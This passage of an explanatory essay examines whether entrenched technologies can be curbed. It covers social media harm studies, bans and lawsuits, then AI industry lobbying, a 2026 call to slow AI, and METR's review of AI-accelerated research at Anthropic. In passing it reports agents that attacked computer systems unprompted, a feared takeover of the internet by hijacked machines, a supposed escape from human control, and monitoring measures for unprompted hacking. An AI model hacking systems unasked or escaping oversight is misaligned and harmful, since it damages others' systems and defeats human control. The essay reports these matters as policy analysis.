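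| Year | Spread of social media | Evidence of harm | Attempts at control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Facebook reaches US colleges, then everyone | | |
| 2016 | | Earliest known experiment in which people quit for at least a week | |
| 2021–2022 | 4.3 billion people, over half the world | Study of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges | US Senate hearing; a federal court starts gathering lawsuits |
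| 2024 | | | US law against TikTok; Australia passes an age limit |
| 2025 | 5.24 billion people | Largest quitting experiment | Australia's age limit takes effect |
| 2026 | | | Verdicts against Meta and YouTube; Meta settles with 29 states |

The college study used surveys from the years around Facebook's expansion, so most of the data existed more than a decade before anyone published the result. The delay therefore had little to do with harm being slow to appear. Better statistical methods helped reveal the effect, and the economist Scott Cunningham pointed out that the method most researchers would have used five years earlier shows no effect in the same data.

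### How large the harm is

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) estimates Facebook's effect on students by comparing colleges that received it earlier with colleges that received it later. For example, if poor mental health rose by 3 points at colleges that had just received Facebook and by 1 point at colleges still waiting for it, the method would attribute the 2-point difference to Facebook. This is valid only if students' mental health would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both groups of colleges.

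"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent. The effect was stronger among students who might feel left out, such as those living off campus. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, which fits the explanation that it led them to compare their lives with others'.

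Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, objects that the result depends on comparing very different students. The first colleges to get Facebook included Harvard, while the last included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. Without those colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving them out could understate the effect, since their students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, still considers the study more promising than most research on the subject.

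In 2019 two other skeptics, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that young people who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm.

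In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the company could not block the results.

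People who left Facebook for the full six weeks reported feeling better by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes measured. By comparison, a different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. Effects were larger among women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram and people over 35 on Facebook, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

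Allcott and colleagues also found that the usual non-experimental methods produced misleading estimates in their data, and that the errors were not always in the same direction. This is a reason to distrust both alarming and reassuring correlations. The skeptics are probably right that quitting for a few weeks helps the average adult only slightly. But people who quit in the experiment still lived among people who hadn't, so the experiment could not measure what would happen if everyone quit.

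### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied that question with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then if all participating students at their college gave it up too. Some answers could lead to real payments and deactivations, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

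| Average answer from current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if other participants are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average student on TikTok is $55 better off using the app than quitting while other students stay, but would be another $24 better off if everyone quit. Being the only student without TikTok is therefore about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Each student who stays makes quitting harder for the others, and no student can fix this by leaving alone.

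This lock-in involves no rival technology, since many users would prefer to have no such product at all. The researchers compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two rival companies in the earlier example. The lock-in also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for non-users. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same economists, gives the example of TikTok hiding comments from people without an account.

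The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students put the chance of the group deactivation happening at only 45 percent. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence at their college, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the economists have since founded a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

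Even so, the study suggests that people's reluctance to give up a technology can be a poor measure of its value. A company that knew only about the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes its users much better off. The same could be true of AI in some settings. For example, a student might wish that nobody used AI to write essays but use it anyway because classmates do.

Many other uses of AI probably don't work this way. The researchers ran the same test on navigation apps and found that people valued them even after accounting for everyone else's use, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. A hospital that uses AI to read scans benefits whether or not other hospitals do, so its reluctance to stop is better evidence of real value. Still, in a separate survey that asked hypothetical questions, many participants wanted companies to release new versions of some products less often.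 If people felt that way about AI models, some users might welcome a slowdown that they would never choose on their own.

### TikTok's missed deadline

US lawmakers passed the law against TikTok because they feared that China's government could use the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched, not because of concerns about mental health. In March 2024, TikTok urged its users to call Congress and oppose the bill. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. President Biden signed it in April.

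The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies could face fines of up to $5,000 for each user they helped reach the app. TikTok said it had 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of January 18. It came back the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement once he took office.

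The law allowed one extension of 90 days if a sale was under way. Trump instead postponed enforcement repeatedly over the course of a year, although he had tried to ban the app in 2020. In January 2026, TikTok moved its American business into a joint venture controlled mostly by American investors, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent.

The law passed with large majorities in both parties and the Supreme Court upheld it, yet existing users lost TikTok for less than a day. Entrenchment probably contributed, because few presidents would want to begin a term by cutting off 170 million people. But Trump had also come to see TikTok as useful for reaching young voters, and a different president might have enforced the law. This was also a fairly easy test of whether a government can act against an entrenched platform, since the government wanted a new owner and was willing to let people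 keep the app.

### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further, requiring the largest platforms since December 10, 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. A platform that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about 35 million US dollars).

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published its first data in July 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Account ownership fell significantly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study*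 (2026) reported that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it.

An independent study led by the University of Newcastle found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85 percent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo. Between 15 and 19 percent reported using a fake account, and some borrowed an account from a friend or relative. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

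The collective trap helps explain why a weak ban may do little good. If only a fifth of the children with accounts lose them, those children miss out while the rest stay online. To relieve the pressure to rejoin, a ban would have to get most of a child's friends off the platforms at about the same time. Schools can do this more easily on a small scale, because a teacher can see whether a pupil has a phone. By early 2026, 34 US states and the District of Columbia had restricted phones in schools.

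These results cover only the first three months, and eSafety mostly blames the platforms' poor age checks. It is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine. The government also defended the ban by comparing it to drinking-age laws (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). The comparison is fair, because some teenagers drink despite those laws and few people conclude that the laws are useless. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have moved toward similar limits.

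### The 2026 trials

US law has protected platforms since 1996 from most liability for what their users post. Recent lawsuits try to avoid this protection by arguing that the companies designed their apps to be addictive. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their platforms as a child, one day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July.

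Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but courts have thousands of similar cases waiting. At that price, 3,000 losses would cost $18 billion.

A larger case reached trial in Oakland, California, in August. Four states were the first of 29 to try claims that Meta had violated their consumer protection laws, and all 29 accused it of illegally collecting children's data (Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Before the trial, the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion, which the judge called unreasonable. She said Meta's estimate of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*).

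Meta settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram (Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). The payment is roughly a month of Meta's revenue, which is enough to affect how a company designs its products but not to threaten its survival.

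Liability worked against Meta, whose products more than half the world uses, and nobody had to give up an account. But it took 22 years from Facebook's launch. That delay may be tolerable for harms that build up slowly and for which courts can award compensation, but not for a catastrophe.

### Why control came late

Governments had little solid research to act on before 2022, which probably explains most of the delay. The companies may have made this worse. The states accused Meta of hiding or playing down what it knew about harm to children, though the settlement ended the trial before the court could decide. AI companies also hold much of the best data on how people use their products, so outsiders could face the same lack of evidence.

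Disagreement among researchers did not prevent action after that. Australia passed its age limit in late 2024, before results from the largest experiment were available and while psychologists were still arguing about the size of the harm. This is mildly encouraging for people who worry that warnings about AI will stay too contested to act on, although an age limit costs far less than a pause in frontier AI development would.

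Entrenchment better explains why the measures were so narrow. Governments targeted children's accounts, design features and TikTok's ownership, and none of the measures described here tried to take social media away from adults. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that such a policy would pass or make sense, since many adults benefit from the platforms. Narrow measures may also be about right if the average harm is as small as the experiment suggests. The case is therefore weaker evidence for the closing-window argument than it first appears, because it can't show how governments would treat an entrenched technology they believed was extremely dangerous.

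Lobbying is the hardest cause to separate from the others. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, passed the US Senate 91–3 in July 2024 but never got a vote in the House before that Congress ended. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying that year. Civil liberties groups also opposed the bill on free speech grounds, so the companies' money may not have been decisive. But doubts about the evidence don't explain the outcome well, since 91 senators had found it good enough, and neither does users' dependence, since the bill would have let people keep their accounts.

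## AI industry spending against limits on development

If Meta's lobbying helped to stop the Kids Online Safety Act, AI companies might also be able to stop limits on AI development. The more they earn, the more they can spend on elections and lobbying. Their investors and employees often own shares that would lose value in a pause. Officials may also come to rely on the economic growth that AI brings. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though he thought that without the AI boom, other spending would have made up some of that growth. In November 2025, President Trump urged Congress to override state AI laws, which he saw as a threat to growth.

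Barnett, the MIRI researcher, thinks company influence and society's dependence on AI make each other worse. He expects AI company leaders to believe sincerely in the benefits of advanced AI, since people who don't are unlikely to rise to the top. He rated company influence as easier to reverse than dependence, so it matters which one is causing the opposition to limits.

AI developers have only recently begun to spend much on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each reported about $3 million for 2025. Meta reported about $26 million that year, but companies don't have to disclose how much they spend on each issue, so the amount that concerned AI isn't public.

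### Who paid, and what they wanted

The election money is larger and easier to trace. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections, according to filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. About 93 percent came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

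The network announced a higher figure in April, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Meta set up its own committees, mostly for state races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists one committee with $45 million and another, for California, with $20 million. Both were still inactive in mid-2026. By then Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, on races in Texas and Illinois.

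The main network on the other side is Public First. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on the condition that none of it go toward electing candidates. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

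| Group | Money | Main known donors | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million raised, $37.3 million spent on races | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million available, $1.9 million spent by mid-2026 | Meta | State politicians friendly to AI development |
| Public First super PACs | $23.3 million spent by late October 2026 | Public First Action, Anthropic staff | Candidates who support AI safeguards |
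| Public First Action | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 | Anthropic | Transparency, rules for severe risks, limits on chip exports |

### Overriding state laws and opposing a pause

The largest fight in Washington was over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. People who support pre-emption don't necessarily oppose a pause, since Congress could override every state AI law and, in the same bill, let a federal agency halt large training runs. A frontier pause would need national rules because a developer could avoid one state's pause by moving to another state.

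Leading the Future wanted a single, light set of AI rules. When it launched, its leaders attacked people who wanted to "slow down AI deployment", according to Fortune (2025). But the network has also supported candidates who want some regulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that all three Democrats it endorsed in May had said that AI needed rules.

Public First opposes pre-emption of state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). When announcing its second gift, Anthropic (2026) went further, saying governments should eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such a power is closer to a freeze on new deployments than to a frontier pause.

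The first major attempt to pre-empt state AI laws failed in 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters called this a moratorium, meaning a pause on regulation rather than on AI. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea, while Amodei argued against it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision from the bill.

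The vote shows that the support of leading AI companies was not enough. It is weak evidence about a pause, because many senators were defending state laws on child safety or musicians' rights. It also can't show what campaign money achieves, since Leading the Future didn't exist yet.

Supporters were soon planning another attempt, the Brennan Center (2025) reported. In November 2025 Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo. Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defense bill and failed again. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes him still pressing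 Congress to act in 2026. Leading the Future was still asking for a national set of rules at the November 2026 election.

Companies may have gained more by negotiating the text of a state law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. The version she agreed to in December was much closer to California's transparency law, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul may have wanted to match California anyway, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved.

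### The primary in New York

Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th district in 2026. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of its spending on races. Public First spent at least $13.2 million supporting him. He finished second in the Democratic primary on June 23, behind Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

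Bores's loss was not clearly a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. People already expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million (Fortune, 2026). The heavy advertising seems mainly to have made Bores better known (WYSU, 2026). Public First's spending also appears to have been ineffective, since the group outspent its rival by more than half and its candidate lost.

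Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about who won the seat. One observer told Fortune that this kind of spending is partly a signal. If the signal worked, legislators would have decided not to introduce some bills, and nobody can count those. Public First was signaling the opposite, that politicians who propose AI rules can expect help.

### The November elections

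AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become.

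The industry spent about $5 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

*Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that industry insiders deny the elections were a verdict on AI. They have a point, because Democrats also won more broadly. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they won both chambers of Congress and took a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, so Graham might have lost even if nobody had mentioned data centers.

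A PAC's overall win rate is an even worse guide to its influence. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that was credited with winning 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats.

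Donating to a candidate who would have won anyway can still help the donor, because the winner may be grateful when a bill comes up. But the industry seems disappointed with the results. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter.

These results are a less reliable guide to a future fight over a pause, because the companies have spent only a small part of what they could. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone took in $79 million about every ten hours. Companies facing a halt to frontier training would have far more to lose than they did from a state transparency law, and they could afford a much bigger campaign.

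### Voters, data centers and AI staff

Limits on AI are popular. In a poll that Anthropic cited in February 2026, 69 percent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred speed. In a poll that year for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

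People gave these answers without having to give anything up, and most voters don't seem to care much about the subject. Fortune reported in June 2026 that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters. A small industry with a strong interest in one bill can often defeat a large majority that pays little attention to it.

Opposition to data centers is much more intense. In November 2026, voters chose to ban, halt or restrict them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Edgewater, Florida, for example, wrote a ban into its city charter (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*). Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping the party win.

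Data centers can bring a town tax revenue and construction work, so these votes are evidence against the idea that people will always protect AI's economic benefits. But residents of Edgewater could vote for the ban and keep every AI service they use, so the votes don't show that people would give up AI itself. Places that hold such votes also probably have more opponents of data centers than average, and many of those opponents object to electricity bills or noise rather than to the dangers of advanced AI.

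Developers need somewhere to put the chips for their next models. If enough towns refuse to host data centers, frontier development could slow while current AI stays in use. This would have some of the effects of a frontier pause, although developers could respond by building abroad.

People with a financial stake in AI don't always oppose limits on it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Altman, OpenAI's CEO, was among the AI leaders who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, although the company's president had helped fund Leading the Future.

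Anthropic is the clearest exception to the idea that revenue pays for campaigns against regulation, because it has grown very fast and funds campaigns for regulation. Critics suspect that it wants rules that would help its business, such as tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. That may well be part of its motive, but a rule that benefits a company can also make people safer.

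### Would the lobbying exist without dependence?

Industries fight regulation whether or not anyone depends on them. Cryptocurrency companies spent $170 million on the 2026 elections, more than twice as much as the AI super PACs, although most American businesses would be unaffected if cryptocurrency disappeared. Wealthy investors who fear a particular law are evidently enough to produce this kind of spending.

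An industry can lobby heavily before or after its products are widely used. Leading the Future raised its first money in 2025, when fewer than one in five American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Google, by contrast, hired its own lobbyist in Washington only after it had gone public, according to News Times (2026), and by then millions of people used its search engine every day.

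Better evidence would come from organizations that use AI but don't sell it. If dependence creates the resistance, hospitals, banks and retailers would probably lobby against limits too, and they would fight a rollback of deployed AI much harder than a pause on frontier development. Lawmakers whose districts use a lot of AI would probably oppose limits even without industry money, and more of them would do so as use spreads. If ordinary business interest is enough to explain the resistance, developers and their investors would probably fund nearly all of it, and lawmakers' votes would follow donations more closely than local AI use.

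So far the second explanation fits better. Leading the Future got almost all of its disclosed money from two investors, an AI executive, and the executive's wife, and none of its largest donors is a hospital or bank. But Build American AI's donors are secret, and users have had little reason to organize because neither pre-emption nor transparency rules would take away their AI.

If this is right, the opposition in 2026 came mostly from the AI industry, an obstacle that Barnett considers reversible. Voters can defeat the candidates an industry supports, and its donors can lose interest, as Leading the Future's donors may have. Opposition from AI's users would be harder to overcome, because a hospital that can't work without AI will still need it after an election.

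## What followed the September 2026 call to slow down

In September 2026, people who sell AI called for AI development to slow down. About a quarter of American businesses were already using AI, so the following months are the most direct test so far of what happens when warnings come after wide deployment.

In his September 12 essay, Amodei warned that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also warned that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

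### Three steps and their supporters

As a first step, Amodei proposed that each frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it, as supervisors do at some banks. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Evaluators give rivals a reason to believe a company that says it has slowed down, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

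In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so this step would need help from governments.

The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

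Leaders of several of the largest AI companies had joined the call by Monday, September 14, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and made the only specific promise among these leaders, that OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed federal safety standards, but said his company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Elon Musk agreed that development should slow. Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also endorsed the call within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed.

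### Trump's response

President Trump pushed back, and Parekh writes that Washington called the whole thing a hoax. But on September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether those models hack into systems unprompted. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

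None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and he said AI companies should police themselves. He also backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The White House had accepted some of what Amodei wanted on checking models, but nothing he wanted on slowing their development.

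### What had changed by December

| Step | What Amodei asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Ongoing, employee-like access at every frontier company | Working at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI; the accord asks for independent outside checks |
| Coordination among democracies | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Voluntary accord without a speed limit; no federal pacing law |
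| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | US steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Anthropic did more by itself than the first step required. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports both measures and adds that the company used the extra time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had moved from capability work to safety and security and that over 100 more were moving.

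Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. It had already released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 that fall, and its Chinese rival Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Anthropic completed a record-breaking share offering in November. Postponing a share offering doesn't directly slow model development, but it leaves a company with less money for computing power and fewer shareholders to answer to.

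Amodei's second essay, on November 30, asked lawmakers to require much more than the companies had done. Under his proposals, a company would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when training or internal use begins, not only at release. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

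### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence for Amodei's first warning came from METR in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

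Its main measure was an index of scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The last column of the table converts each result into months of progress at the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) | What 12 months now equal at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
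| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, possibly near 1.3 or 3 | 24 months, possibly near 16 or 36 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). By simple arithmetic, Anthropic would then have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training by itself. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so progress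 on messier work may have been slower.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since helping others move faster would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capability and safety research, so METR has not verified the company's figures on that split.

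Outsiders can't learn much from released products either. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with data from unreleased models. A company that pauses releases but continues training will make this problem worse, unless its evaluators can publish what they see.

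METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But it finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, this happened two months before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic did not declare it.

The assessment can't show whether the call slowed anything, because METR finished its work before the postponed training was due to start. But the delay looks small compared with the acceleration. If a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace loses six weeks in a year, it still averages about 1.7 times that pace. This calculation overstates the delay's effect, because other research continues while the main training run is on hold.

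### Was it a serious attempt to slow down?

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep its rivals behind. Karpf's argument did not depend on Amodei being insincere, and he mainly concluded that the industry should not regulate itself.

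Commercial advantage explains the call for common limits better than it explains what Anthropic did alone. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of it. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had said in June that it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. By November it had gone somewhat further.

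In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) objects that a 14-day wait before each new model generation is far too little. He supposes that AI will escape human control six generations after it starts building its own successors, in which case the waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do.

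Amodei said that capabilities must improve more slowly, but he never proposed a halt. He wrote in his first essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in his second he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. So it would be unfair to count every new model as a broken promise. But by December nobody outside the companies could tell whether capabilities were improving more slowly.

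### Competition or dependence

The clearest evidence that competition between companies limited the slowdown is that Amodei recommends a legal waiting period for all companies, starting at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of only 14 days on its own. The last two versions of Fable came out about ten weeks apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait keeps a new model out of capability research for a fifth of the time before the next release, and a 60-day wait would keep it out for most of that time. If there are six generations of models, as Häggström assumes, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to a delay of 12 to 18 months, compared with 84 days under Anthropic's policy.

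Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it, so competition may not explain the whole difference. The Straits Times also attributes the difference to investors, who want new models sooner. Investors' influence is hard to separate from competition because they mostly fear losing ground to a rival. OpenAI's decision to postpone its offering shows that a company can limit investors' influence, at least for a while. Anthropic's delay did not obviously hurt its share price, which was up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement.

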